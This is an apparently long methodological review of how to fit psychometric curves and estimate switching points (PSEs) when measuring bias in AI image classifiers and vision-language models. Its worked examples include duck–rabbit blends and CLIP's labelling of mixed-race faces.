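Both methods assume 500 independent choices. AI studies often violate this assumption by sampling many answers about each of a few images. If one face at α = 0.5 looks unusually male, all the answers about it lean towards "male", and sampling more answers about that face will not correct for this.

Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect,

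1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the number of answers per image and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same image at a given α. The variance grows by this factor, and the standard error by its square root. The next table assumes ρ = 0.2 and always has 100 answers at each level.

| Images per level | Answers per image | Design effect | Standard error of the PSE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
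| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.0085 | 0.42 to 0.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.8 | 0.014 | 0.41 to 0.47 |
| 5 | 20 | 4.8 | 0.019 | 0.40 to 0.48 |
| 2 | 50 | 10.8 | 0.028 | 0.39 to 0.49 |

With two images per level, the 100 answers carry about as much information as nine independent ones. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns that treating grouped answers as independent makes the intervals of language-model evaluations too narrow. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations, reports that the correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones.

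The table still understates the uncertainty if the same source pairs supply the images at every level. A pair whose female face looks rather masculine shifts the whole curve, so the errors at the five levels don't average out. If the PSE varies between source pairs with a standard deviation of 0.06, ten pairs give a standard error of at least 0.06/√10, or 0.019, no matter how many answers the researcher collects.

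Hu and colleagues, for example, simulated 19 participants for each classifier, to match their 19 human participants, by drawing 19 sets of answers from the classifier's probabilities for the same images. Drawing 1,900 sets would make the standard error across simulated participants ten times smaller without showing the classifier any new images.

One remedy is to resample the source pairs instead of the answers. With ten pairs, the researcher draws ten at random with replacement, so some may appear twice and others not at all. The researcher keeps all the answers for each drawn pair at every level, fits a curve, records the PSE and repeats the process a few thousand times. A parametric bootstrap would not help, because it also treats the answers as independent.

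The right unit to resample depends on what the claim is meant to cover. Resampling images supports a claim about other images from the same pairs, while resampling source pairs supports a claim about other faces. If the claim should hold for other wordings of the question, the researcher needs several prompts and must resample those too.

Ten pairs are not many for this purpose. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of about 50 groups for standard errors that adjust for grouping. According to the same paper, tests designed to give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time when there are only 11 to 20 groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that the usual adjustment fails for small evaluations, and recommends a Bayesian model that includes the groups.

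A multilevel model does this for a psychometric curve. For source pair j, the log-odds of choosing the second cue are

β(α − PSE − uⱼ),

where uⱼ is that pair's own shift. The model assumes that the shifts follow a bell curve centred on zero, and it estimates their spread along with β and the average PSE. It can also include a shift for each prompt.

Researchers increasingly use such models in studies of people. *The length of a piece of string* lets the curve's position and slope vary between observers judging length. *Attention modulates the effects of stimulus brightness and contrast on time perception* fits a single model to all its data because fitting a separate curve for every person and condition would have required a very long experiment.

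The same approach can test whether a uniform shifts the boundary between "male" and "female". If U is 1 for faces in uniform and 0 for the others, the log-odds are b₀ + b₁α + b₂U. The PSE without the uniform is −b₀/b₁, and the uniform shifts it by −b₂/b₁. For example, if b₀ = −6.6, b₁ = 15 and b₂ = −0.45, the PSE without the uniform is 0.44 and the shift is 0.03.

Psignifit 4 handles unexplained scatter differently. It lets the probability at each level vary around the curve and widens the intervals if the points scatter more than expected by chance. This works less well when a few source pairs shift every level together, because the points can then lie close to a curve that is in the wrong place.

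### Choosing levels and trial numbers

According to Wichmann and Hill, a typical experiment on people has between 4 and 10 levels, with 20 to 100 trials at each. In their simulations with six levels, a total of 120 trials was too few for some arrangements of levels.

In the invented experiment, putting all the levels near the PSE, with 100 choices at each of 0.40, 0.42, 0.44, 0.46 and 0.48, would reduce the standard error of the PSE from 0.0085 to 0.0061 but raise that of β from 1.3 to 3.3. The researcher would also have to know the PSE in advance. If it were really 0.60, the model would choose the second cue at most 14% of the time at any of these levels.

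Wichmann and Hill found a greater loss of precision in tasks scored by the percentage of correct answers. Their two arrangements without a level where observers were right at least 95% of the time generally gave intervals more than twice as wide as those from the best arrangement. Levels near the ends of the curve help fix its slope. In the invented data, the choices at α = 0.7 supply only 3% of W but 19% of S. A sensible plan is a short trial run across the whole continuum, followed by five to nine levels covering shares from about 5% to 95%.

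The number of choices needed depends on the size of the shift the researcher wants to detect. In the study by Freeman and colleagues, the janitor's clothes moved the PSE by about 0.013. With the invented curve, an 80% chance of detecting a shift that small would take about 3,350 independent choices in each of two conditions. Showing the same faces in both outfits would reduce this number, because differences between faces would largely cancel out.

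### Fixed levels or adaptive methods

An adaptive method uses the earlier answers to choose each stimulus. A typical Bayesian version keeps a probability for every combination of PSE and β. Before each trial, it calculates which α is expected to reduce the uncertainty most, shows that stimulus, and updates the probabilities after the answer.

The Smith-Kettlewell Eye Research Institute's *A Faster, More Reliable Way to Measure Visual Perception* (July 2026) reports that, in simulations, the two best adaptive methods located the threshold of typical observers about 11 times more accurately than fixed levels did. The researchers had designed one of those two methods themselves. Fixed levels waste the most trials when the threshold could be almost anywhere, whereas α can only lie between 0 and 1.

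Adaptive methods are less useful for AI models than for people, because a model does not get tired and fixed levels let a researcher send all the queries at once. Adaptive methods also tend to return to the same few images near the PSE, which makes the problem of repeated answers worse. An adaptive method should track each answer order separately, since position bias gives the two orders different PSEs.

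Adaptive methods also depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Some of Smith-Kettlewell's simulated observers got better as the task became easier, then got worse again. Methods that assumed a steadily rising curve missed the true threshold by more than 4,000% after 120 trials, although the best two stayed accurate when the researchers configured them for such observers. Answers near the middle of a continuum between two cues can be just as irregular, as they were for the "green" fruit.

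The researcher must also decide in advance what to measure. *ALINE* (2025) trains a neural network to choose the stimuli. It found that QUEST+, an established method, estimated lapse and guess rates poorly because it mostly chose stimuli that were informative about the threshold and slope. For a first experiment on a new model, fixed stimulus levels are usually better.

### Goodness of fit

Software will fit an S-shaped curve to almost any data, so the researcher has to check how well it describes them. The usual measure is the deviance,

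D = 2 Σ {k ln[k/(nP)] + (n − k) ln[(n − k)/(n − nP)]},

where k is the number of choices of the second cue at a level and nP is the number the curve predicts. It is zero if the curve passes exactly through every point.

If the curve is correct and each level has many trials, the deviance roughly follows a chi-square distribution. Its degrees of freedom equal the number of levels minus the number of fitted parameters. With five levels and two parameters, there are three degrees of freedom, and a correct curve would have a deviance above 7.81 only about 5% of the time.

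The invented data have a deviance of about 0.02. Only about one real experiment in a thousand would fit that well, so readers should be suspicious of such a result. Wichmann and Hill note that fits "too good to be true" can arise when researchers remove outliers without reporting it, and that such fits are more common in the literature than one would hope.

The chi-square cut-off is unreliable when there are few trials per level. In one simulation by Wichmann and Hill with 240 levels and two trials at each, it would have rejected 90% of correct curves. In other simulations, it failed to reject most of the curves it should have. They found that large errors were common with fewer than 20 trials per level, however many levels there were. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues had only ten answers at each of their 160 contrast levels, so a chi-square test would be a poor check on their curves.

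The better check is to generate about 10,000 data sets from the fitted curve, calculate the deviance of each, and see whether the deviance of the real data is unusually large among them. If the answers come in groups, the simulated answers must be grouped too.

Hu and colleagues fitted each curve to ten images per level. They averaged the deviances of their 19 human or simulated participants and accepted any average below 5.99, the cut-off for a single fit with two degrees of freedom. This standard is lenient for an average. If the curves were correct, the chi-square distribution would give an average deviance of about 2, and the mean of 19 would seldom exceed 3. Several of the classifiers' averages were above 4, so some of those curves may fit badly, but with so few images, only a simulation could show whether they do.

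A curve can also have a systematic error even when its deviance is low. Wichmann and Hill describe a data set with ten levels and an unremarkable deviance of 8.34, in which the gaps between the points and the curve had a correlation of −0.61 with the curve's predictions. A correlation that low occurred in under 0.2% of simulations. A plot of the gaps at each α often reveals such a pattern.

### What a failed fit looks like

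The following invented results show four common failures, with 100 choices at each of the same five levels.

| Problem | Choices of the second cue | What the fit gives |
|---|---|---|
| Flat curve | 52, 55, 51, 56, 54 | β = 0.2, PSE = −0.2 |
| Step between two levels | 0, 0, 100, 100, 100 | β grows without limit; any PSE between 0.4 and 0.5 fits |
| Curve that falls back | 11, 35, 71, 60, 30 | PSE = 0.64, deviance about 86 |
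| PSE outside the tested range | 2, 4, 9, 18, 33 | PSE = 0.79, standard error 0.034 |

A flat curve has no meaningful PSE because the model's choices barely depend on α. A few different answers would greatly change the fitted −0.2. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simple visual comparisons and excluded one model's size judgments because they were close to chance and mainly reflected a response bias.

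When the curve is shallow, the PSE can also exaggerate a preference. Kumaran and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 7B which of two cities, A or B, had more people. It was right only 62% of the time and favoured option A. The two answers were equally likely (the PSE) when city B had about 1.7 times as many people as city A. By their fitted curve, the model would choose A about 67% of the time when the populations were equal. In a task about the size of circles, the same model chose one of the two answers only about 12.5% of the time at the true boundary. This preference was much stronger, but the PSE stayed close to the boundary because the curve was steep.

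If the curve jumps between two adjacent levels, the researcher should report the interval between them as the range containing the PSE, or test finer levels within it. If the curve rises and then falls, no single PSE describes the data, and the researcher should recheck the stimuli. If the PSE lies outside the tested range, its estimated value depends on the assumed shape of the curve, so the researcher should test a wider range of levels.

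*An Adaptation-Induced Repulsion Illusion in Tactile Spatial Perception* let human participants continue only if they gave one answer at least 70% of the time at one end of the scale and at most 30% at the other. This rule would exclude the flat curve in the table, but also the one with its PSE at 0.79. A study of bias that dropped every model failing the rule could therefore lose the most biased ones, so it should first extend the range of stimuli to the pure cues.

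Leaving lapses out of the fit is a harder mistake to notice because the curve can still look reasonable. Suppose the researcher adds 100 choices at α = 1 to the original data, and the model picks the second cue in only 95 of them. The original curve predicts almost no errors there. With λ fixed at 0, the curve can accommodate the five errors only by becoming shallower, so β falls from 15 to 11.7 and the JND rises from 0.15 to 0.19, while the PSE moves by only 0.002.

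Wichmann and Hill show a larger effect in one person's data, with about 50 trials at each of six levels. A single mistake at the easiest level nearly halved the fitted slope, from 1.045 to 0.560. Letting λ vary raised it to 1.062. Collecting more data does not correct the distortion, which stays the same size while the interval around the wrong slope narrows.

### Reading the probabilities directly

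The researcher doesn't need to fit a curve if they can read the model's probabilities at fine steps of α, such as 0.01. The PSE is then the α at which the probability of the second cue crosses 50%. If that probability is 48% at α = 0.43 and 52% at α = 0.44, linear interpolation puts the PSE at 0.435. Reading the probabilities directly avoids sampling error from the answers, and the fine steps make it easy to see if the curve crosses 50% more than once.

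The stimuli still add uncertainty, so the researcher should find the crossing for each source pair and report the average and spread. Kumaran and colleagues handled variation between stimuli in a similar way. They made many images with the same strength of evidence but different incidental details, and read the difference between the two answers' scores directly.

For a classifier that returns only a label, the researcher can check the two ends of the sequence, then repeatedly halve the interval that contains the switch from one label to the other. Seven queries after the first two locate the switch to within 0.008. This works only if the answers are deterministic and switch once, so a few sequences are worth checking in full.

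### What to report

Readers need enough detail to recalculate the PSE and judge its uncertainty. Every study should give:

- the definition of α, the levels tested, and the numbers of source pairs, images, prompts and answers per image
- the model's version and settings, the order of the answers, and the number of refusals and invalid replies
- the count of each answer at every level, including levels left out of the fit
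- the formula for the curve, the treatment of lapses, and the software
- the PSE, the slope and the JND with its definition, each with an interval and the unit that the researcher resampled
- the reference point, the goodness of fit, and any model or stimulus excluded, with the reason.

Even a careful paper can report an estimate that lies outside its own confidence interval. Hu and colleagues report a human slope of 6.20 with a 95% interval of 4.39 to 5.89, and most of their other slopes also lie above their intervals. The estimates and intervals may come from different calculations, but readers cannot tell which to trust without the individual answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluations should publish results for every item. For a psychometric study, that means one row per answer, with the image, its source pair, α, the prompt,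 the order of the options and the reply.

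## Results from ambiguous animals and mixed-race faces

Hu and colleagues measured where people and image classifiers switch from "duck" to "rabbit" on the same 300 generated pictures. The rabbit share of the text blend is α, so a negative bias (a PSE below 0.5) means that "duck" and "rabbit" responses are tied when the blend is less than half "rabbit".

Twenty people from a university community took part on their own computers or phones. They saw each picture for half a second and then chose a label as quickly and accurately as they could. The researchers dropped one person whose answers looked unrealistic, which left 19. The eight classifiers were all trained on ImageNet and ranged from AlexNet, a 2012 design, to a vision transformer. Another 20 people and the same classifiers then labeled blends of elephants and rabbits. The table gives the bias at each of the image generator's six guidance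 scales.

| Guidance scale | Duck–rabbit: people | Duck–rabbit: classifiers | Elephant–rabbit: people | Elephant–rabbit: classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −0.006 | −0.138 to −0.073 | 0.026 | −0.009 to 0.031 |
| 5 | −0.022 | −0.111 to −0.069 | −0.006 | −0.035 to 0.012 |
| 7.5 | −0.020 | −0.101 to −0.045 | 0.001 | −0.039 to 0.023 |
| 10 | −0.031 | −0.090 to −0.059 | −0.006 | −0.035 to 0.027 |
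| 12.5 | −0.011 | −0.074 to −0.045 | −0.019 | −0.061 to 0.029 |
| 15 | −0.015 | −0.070 to −0.036 | 0.013 | −0.054 to 0.006 |

People and classifiers both leaned towards "rabbit" over "duck", and every classifier leaned further than people did at every guidance scale. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the fitted curves imply that people called an even blend a rabbit about 60% of the time, while a typical classifier did so about 90% of the time.

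The effects in the elephant experiment are smaller and go in both directions. Hu and colleagues conclude that people were again less biased than the classifiers, but at the lowest guidance scale the people's shift towards "elephant" was larger than the shifts of seven of the eight classifiers. Across both experiments, the classifiers other than AlexNet, which usually leaned towards "elephant", were closer to "rabbit" than the people were in 41 of 42 comparisons. These classifiers may just tend to answer "rabbit". Blends of ducks and elephants would test this, because neither answer would be "rabbit".

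### Possible causes of the rabbit shift

Hu and colleagues leave open whether the shift comes from the classifiers' training or from the generated pictures. The pictures clearly matter, because AlexNet's bias in the duck experiment shrank from −0.138 to −0.036 as the guidance scale rose, while its weights stayed the same.

Poor recognition is unlikely to have caused the shifts, because the classifiers labelled plain ducks and rabbits almost perfectly. At a guidance scale of 2.5 they made no mistakes on those pictures, yet most classifiers had their largest shift at that scale.

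The scoring could account for part of the shift. Hu and colleagues averaged each classifier's probabilities over two duck classes and three rabbit classes, so that the extra rabbit class gave rabbits no advantage, then rescaled the two averages to add up to 100%. But they didn't count ImageNet's goose class towards "duck", or its "tusker" class, for animals with tusks, towards "elephant". If a duck-like hybrid lost half its duck probability to "goose", the odds of "rabbit" would double. On a curve with a steepness β of about 30, typical of these classifiers, that would move the PSE by about 0.02, roughly a quarter of the usual shift. The check with plain ducks and rabbits used the same rescaled probabilities, so it could not have revealed such a loss.

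Texture might also explain the shift. Earlier research found that networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture much more than people do. If many blends have fur on a duck-shaped body, people might judge the animal by its shape while classifiers rely on the fur. The shift would then result from the classifier and the generator together.

The confidence intervals for the classifiers are less informative than they look, because they come from simulated participants rather than separate observers. It is fairer to treat the eight classifiers as eight observers. Their average bias at a guidance scale of 7.5 is −0.078, with a 95% interval of about −0.094 to −0.063. People's bias, −0.020, is well outside that interval. The interval is probably still too narrow, because all eight classifiers were trained on the same collection of photographs.

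Hu and colleagues also found steeper curves for most classifiers than for people. The mismatch between their printed slopes and intervals does not seem to affect this ranking. At a guidance scale of 10, for example, the intervals for six of the eight classifiers lie entirely above the interval for people. A steeper curve does not necessarily mean finer perception, because people, unlike the classifiers, answered quickly after a brief glimpse.

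### Mixed-race faces in CLIP

Where a model draws the line between duck and rabbit has no social consequences, but the same kind of test can examine how it labels people. *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan, 2022) tested CLIP for hypodescent, the habit of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the parent group with lower status. The best-known form is the "one-drop rule" in the United States, under which some states legally classified anyone with any known Black ancestry as Black.

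The researchers used photographs of American volunteers who had reported their own race or ethnicity. For each comparison, they paired a Black, Asian or Latino face with a White face of the same gender and used an image generator to produce 19 intermediate images. Each comparison had 1,000 such series of 21 images. For every image, they recorded whether CLIP scored it as more similar to a caption such as "a photo of a Black person" or to the same caption with "White".

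They report the percentage of images that received the minority label at several steps. The last column below uses those percentages to give a straight-line estimate of the minority share at which images would receive the two labels equally often.

| Faces | Minority label at an even blend | Minority label at 25% minority | Minority share at the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian–White women | 89.1% | 52.7% | 20–25% |
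| Latina–White women | 75.8% | 50.3% | about 25% |
| Black–White women | 69.7% | 18.6% | about 41% |
| Black–White men | 53.8% | 10.8% | about 48% |
| Asian–White men | 47.2% | 11.1% | about 52% |
| Latino–White men | 45.2% | 19.9% | about 53% |

The researchers found hypodescent in four of the six comparisons, with the strongest effects for women. They based this finding mainly on the percentages at the even blend (the midpoint) and did not fit a psychometric curve. A midpoint percentage depends on the slope of the curve as well as its position, so it is not a PSE. For women, the Latina–White and Black–White results differ by only six percentage points at the midpoint, but their ties are about 16 points apart. The Asian–White and Latina–White results for women have similar ties but quite different midpoint percentages.

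Each series switches to "White" at its own point, so the slope here reflects variation between pairs of faces, and the midpoint percentage is roughly the share of series that have not yet switched.

The result for Black–White men is too close to 50% to support a firm conclusion. If the 1,000 series were independent, the 95% interval around 53.8% would run from about 51% to 57%. But the database contains only 597 people, so each minority face had to appear in many series. If each appeared in ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between its results, the interval would widen to about 49–59%. The three results for women would remain well above 50%.

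### The nearly constant "White" similarity

Wolfe and colleagues also examined the similarities behind these choices. As the faces changed from Black to White, their similarity to the "Black" caption fell, but their similarity to "White" hardly changed. Across all the images in a comparison, similarity to "White" had a standard deviation of 0.007 to 0.010, compared with 0.013 to 0.028 for the minority labels.

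This affects how to interpret the tie. Suppose, with invented numbers, that similarity to "Black" falls steadily from 0.30 at the Black end to 0.25 at the White end, while similarity to "White" stays at w. If α is the White share of the face, the labels tie where

0.30 − 0.05α = w.

| Similarity to "White" (w) | White share at the tie (α) | Apparent bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.6 | towards "Black" |
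| 0.275 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.28 | 0.4 | towards "White" |

CLIP's choice effectively depends on whether the face looks Black enough to exceed a nearly fixed level, rather than on a comparison of the evidence for Black and for White. Shifting that level by 0.01 reverses the apparent bias, and a small change in the caption could shift it that much. Wolfe and colleagues acknowledge that other captions might give other results, but they tested only the standard wording. The tie therefore reflects both how highly CLIP scores the word "White" for faces in general and how it represents mixed-race faces.

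The researchers interpret the constant similarity as evidence that CLIP treats White as the default race. To support this, they correlated the images' similarity to "White" with their similarity to "a photo of a person". The correlations were between 0.60 and 0.82, compared with 0.11 to 0.40 for the minority labels. CLIP may have learned this default from internet captions, which seldom mention that a person is White.

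CLIP's developers found further evidence that the "White" label works poorly. When they tested the model on real photographs with seven racial and ethnic labels, it chose "White" for only 58.3% of the people whom human raters had labelled White. For the other six groups, it matched the raters 91.3% of the time.

Later CLIP models have the same weakness. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP models with human ratings of 1,004 generated faces. Among models trained on the largest dataset, the average correlation was 0.82 for how Asian a face looked but 0.00 for how White it looked. Part of this contrast may come from the scoring, which subtracted each face's similarity to "a photo of someone". If CLIP treats "White" and "someone" almost identically, the subtraction leaves little more than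 noise.

The two-label test also could not show when a third label matched a face better than either of the two. When Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan added "mixed race" as a label for the Black–White male faces, the images in the middle of the series were on average more similar to it in CLIP than to "Black" or "White". However, similarity to "mixed race" peaked towards the Black end, not at the even blend, so CLIP was probably not recognising an equal mixture.

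Finally, the researchers measured whether each face was closer to 25 pleasant words or 25 unpleasant ones. Faces more similar to the "Black" label tended to be closer to the unpleasant words, with correlations of 0.48 for men and 0.41 for women. Among Asian–White faces, those more similar to the "Asian" label tended to be closer to the pleasant words, even though the women in this comparison were the most likely to receive a minority label at the midpoint. A researcher therefore cannot infer a negative attitude to a group from an early switch to its label, or infer an early switch from a negative attitude.

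### Comparison with people

Wolfe and colleagues modelled their test on experiments with human participants in *Evidence for Hypodescent and Racial Hierarchy* (Ho, Sidanius and colleagues, 2011). Ho and colleagues made one Black, one Asian and one White face, each by combining four photographs of men from that group. Participants started with one face and kept pressing a button that changed it slightly towards another race, until they thought the person belonged to the new group.

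In the first of two such experiments, with 50 people and steps of 5%, participants started calling a face minority when it was 46.67% minority, but didn't start calling a face White until it was 65.20% White. In the second, with 86 people and steps of 1%, the thresholds were 45.82% minority and 59.57% White.

These thresholds combine two effects. People may keep their original answer too long, which would raise both thresholds. They may also place the boundary nearer the White end, which would lower the minority threshold and raise the White one. If people are equally slow to switch in both directions, converting both thresholds to minority shares and averaging them separates the two effects. In the first experiment, participants switched at 46.67% minority when coming from the White end and at 34.80% when coming from the minority end. The average, 40.7%, estimates the boundary, and participants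 switched about six points past it in each direction.

The same calculation for each group allows a rough comparison with CLIP. The figures are the minority shares at which the two answers tie for male faces.

| Male faces | People, 5% steps | People, 1% steps | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black–White | 40% | 41% | 48% |
| Asian–White | 42% | 45% | 52% |

For male faces, people shifted more towards the minority label than CLIP did. CLIP's strongest effects were for women, but the human morphing experiments used only male faces. In separate experiments, where people read family trees instead of viewing faces, Ho and colleagues found that hypodescent tended to be weaker for women. Wolfe and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that CLIP might be more sensitive to signs of race in women's faces because internet captions describe women's appearance more often than men's.

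The 86 participants also did a task closer to CLIP's, in which they saw one blended face at a time and had two seconds to answer "minority" or "White". They labeled evenly blended faces "minority" significantly more often than "White", for both Black–White and Asian–White blends.

Ho and colleagues argue that the pictures alone cannot explain their results, because the Black–White boundary differed from the Asian–White boundary only when participants started from the minority face, and a flaw in the pictures should have affected both directions. This is a reasonable defence of the difference between the two groups, but it does not establish that 50% was the neutral point for either. Each group also had only one composite face, so an unusually distinctive composite could have shifted the boundary.

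### Asian–Caucasian faces in people and networks

Li and Ying (2022), in *Disrupted visual input unveils the computational details of artificial neural networks*, measured PSEs for people and networks on the same faces. They blended an average East Asian man into an average Caucasian man in 21 steps, showing only the inner features of the face. Thirty people labelled each face as Asian or Caucasian 20 times. Li and Ying also trained seven networks for this task on about 21,000 photographs, split almost equally between the two groups.

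The people's average PSE was 0.362, so a face needed to be only 36% Asian to reach a tie. The networks had the following PSEs with colour and greyscale versions of the faces.

| Network | Colour | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.213 | 0.361 |
| VGG11 | 0.291 | 0.366 |
| VGG13 | 0.325 | 0.351 |
| VGG16 | 0.210 | 0.397 |
| DenseNet | 0.338 | 0.223 |
| MobileNet | 0.312 | 0.431 |
| EfficientNet | 0.213 | 0.215 |

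Every PSE is below 0.5, so if 0.5 were the reference point, the people and all seven networks would be biased towards "Asian", even though the networks had learned from balanced data. The simplest explanation is that the middle of this continuum looks more Asian than Caucasian. Hypodescent, the habit of assigning mixed faces to the minority group, fits poorly. Li and Ying work at a university in China, where East Asians are the majority, so if their participants were mostly local, hypodescent would have pushed their answers towards "Caucasian".

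The PSEs of several networks also depended heavily on colour. Removing colour from the same faces raised VGG16's PSE from 0.210 to 0.397 and lowered DenseNet's from 0.338 to 0.223.

Li and Ying judged a network humanlike if its PSE did not differ significantly from the average of the 30 people. Only five of the 14 results in the table meet this test. But people differ from each other much more than the test allows for. The average's reported standard error of 0.012 implies that individual PSEs had a standard deviation of about 0.066, so most people would fall between 0.23 and 0.49. Nine of the 14 network results lie in that range. For example, VGG11's PSE of 0.291 in colour differs significantly from the human average but would be unremarkable for an individual.

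A matching PSE is also weak evidence that a network judges faces as people do. When the researchers covered both eyes, VGG16's PSE in colour rose from 0.210 to 0.375, close to that of people who saw the whole face. VGG13's rose from 0.325 to 0.541, which would change its apparent bias from "Asian" to "Caucasian". Covering the nose distorted the curves of all seven networks so badly that they had no usable PSE.

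### Evidence from newer models

Recent studies of vision-language models use parts of this method, but rarely to locate a boundary between social groups. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues, 2026) tested five LLaVA models, which connect CLIP's image encoder to a language model. The researchers rotated the duck–rabbit drawing one degree at a time and measured the probabilities the models gave to duck and rabbit words at the start of their answers. The models favoured "duck" when the drawing was upright, but switched to "rabbit" after a slight rotation.

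The models might have learned about this famous drawing from the internet, so the researchers also generated 50 new pictures designed to look like a duck or a rabbit depending on their rotation. Between 37 and 44 of these pictures, depending on the model, produced a reversal. The researchers fitted a logistic curve for each picture and used the curve's 50% point to line the pictures up, not to measure bias. This was appropriate because no angle of rotation is an obvious reference point for measuring bias.

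A hint in the question, such as "It starts with 'r'", made "rabbit" a more likely answer for the ambiguous drawing. Such hints had almost no effect on pictures that clearly showed only the other animal. Position bias similarly matters only near the PSE.

These pictures also suit a two-label test unusually well. Even near the boundary, LLaVA-1.5 7B assigned only about 10% of the probability to answers naming more than one animal. The model was able to name both, since it assigned such answers at least 98% of the probability when a picture showed a duck and a rabbit side by side.

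Other ambiguous pictures are less suitable. In *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, Agate (2026) collected 40 descriptions from LLaVA-1.6 for each of 83 ambiguous pictures. For ten pictures, at least 95% of the descriptions mentioned neither interpretation. When Agate asked "Is this an X or a Y?" about these ten, the model chose an answer for all of them. For seven, the answers split at least 70 to 30, which a researcher using only the forced question could easily have reported as a bias.

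About 92% of the descriptions of Agate's duck–rabbit pictures favoured the duck, whereas the classifiers in the study by Hu and colleagues favoured the rabbit. The studies tested different models, and one used ambiguous drawings while the other used blends. Neither result shows that AI models generally prefer ducks or rabbits.

Agate also found that features associated with both animals were active in the model's image encoder for all 12 duck–rabbit pictures. Strengthening the rabbit features changed a third of the descriptions to "rabbit". These results suggest that the preference for "duck" arises mostly after the image encoder, but the evidence comes from one model and lacks a comparison with randomly chosen features.

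Research on social bias in newer models mostly compares groups without a continuum between them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, gave five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strict 2AFC task. They started with 48 photographs of people at work and used an image editor to make ten versions of each, covering five racial or ethnic groups and two genders, while keeping the clothes, pose and background the same. The models saw two versions and chose which person appeared to earn more, appeared more educated, or would be more comfortable to approach.

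The models tended to choose men for income and women for safety. On income, they often ranked White men high and Black women low. Because the two pictures in a pair differ in little except the face, these choices are better evidence of social bias than a single off-centre PSE. However, they do not show how much other evidence it would take to outweigh the preference. If a model always picks the White man as the higher earner, a slightly more expensive suit on the other person might still change its choice.

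Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and kept it only if the model chose the same person both times. They discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because of refusals. Dropping the inconsistent pairs makes preferences look stronger, because those pairs are often near-ties. Suppose a model consistently chooses one group in 50 pairs and the other group in 30, and chooses by position in the other 20. The first group's win rate is 62.5% if those 20 pairs are dropped and 60% if they are counted as ties.

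*Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) instead asks about one picture at a time, with questions such as "Does the person look affectionate?", and compares the probability of "yes" between groups. This too gives differences between groups rather than a switching point. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues fit psychometric curves to the responses of a more recent model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, but the task was to detect faint patterns.

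Most of the evidence on switching points between social groups therefore still comes from older models. The results for mixed-race faces come from one version of CLIP, released in 2021, and from small face networks designed between 2012 and 2021. Hu and colleagues tested only ImageNet classifiers and list vision-language models as future work.

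## What a shifted switching point does and does not show

A model that switches from "male" to "female" at α = 0.44 may place the boundary between male and female faces there, or it may just favour the answer "female". The blended faces might also look more female than expected from α. Each of these produces the same psychometric curve.

To see why, let the log-odds of the answer "female" be

k(α − m) + b,

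where k is the steepness of the curve, m is the model's internal midpoint and b is its leaning towards answering "female". At α = m, the model's representation of the face favours neither answer. The log-odds are zero at

PSE = m − b/k.

Suppose k = 15. With m = 0.50 and b = 0.9, the log-odds are 15(α − 0.50) + 0.9, or 15α − 6.6. With m = 0.44 and b = 0, they are 15(α − 0.44), which is also 15α − 6.6. The two models give the same probabilities at every blend, although only the second has an off-centre midpoint.

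If the blending software makes every face look as female as a face s further along the scale should, the PSE becomes m − s − b/k, and even more combinations of m, s, b and k give the same PSE.

| Cause | m | b | s | PSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-centre internal midpoint | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Leaning towards "female" | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Faces that look too female | 0.50 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
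| A mixture of all three | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Two shifts that cancel out | 0.56 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.50 |

The last row shows that a PSE of exactly 0.5 does not establish that a model is unbiased.

What to do about a shift depends on its cause. Rewording the question may remove a leaning towards one answer, and moving the cut-off between the answers can often correct it. An off-centre midpoint would probably also affect other tasks that use the same representation. If the stimuli caused the shift, there is nothing in the model to fix.

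### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have argued over this ambiguity for decades. Some hoped that a response bias could be detected because it would flatten the curve, since people would find it hard to keep to an artificial rule. *Observers can voluntarily shift their psychometric functions without losing sensitivity* (Morgan, Dillenburger and colleagues, 2011) tested this on three observers, two of whom co-wrote the paper. The observers saw three fuzzy dots in a row for a fifth of a second and judged whether the middle dot was above or below the line between the other two. In some sessions they answered normally, and in others they pressed one particular button whenever they were unsure.

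All three observers shifted their curves without a significant change in slope, because answering "up" unless the evidence for "down" exceeds some amount is the same as moving a single cut-off, which adds no noise. One observer's PSE moved from −0.57 to 1.00, as a percentage of the distance between the dots, while the standard deviation of the curve rose only from 2.11 to 2.29.

Morgan and colleagues worried that some published effects might have arisen this way. For example, an earlier experiment had found that imagining a moving pattern shifts the PSE for real motion. That shift was less than 30% of the curve's standard deviation, whereas observers in the dot task produced shifts of roughly 30% to 70% on request. Participants who guess what an experimenter hopes to find could produce a similar shift without meaning to. Language models may be even less naive than psychology students, since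 their training text probably includes papers describing the effect.

Other researchers had used signal detection theory to separate the two, taking a change in sensitivity, d′, as evidence of a perceptual effect and a change in the criterion measure, c, as evidence of a response bias. In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues showed that this inference is mistaken. They simulated the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer or shorter depending on the direction of the tails at its ends. The simulated observers judged lines of 5 and 7 centimetres as "long" or "short". The tails changed the perceived lengths by 13% but did not change the decision rule, so the bias was perceptual by construction.

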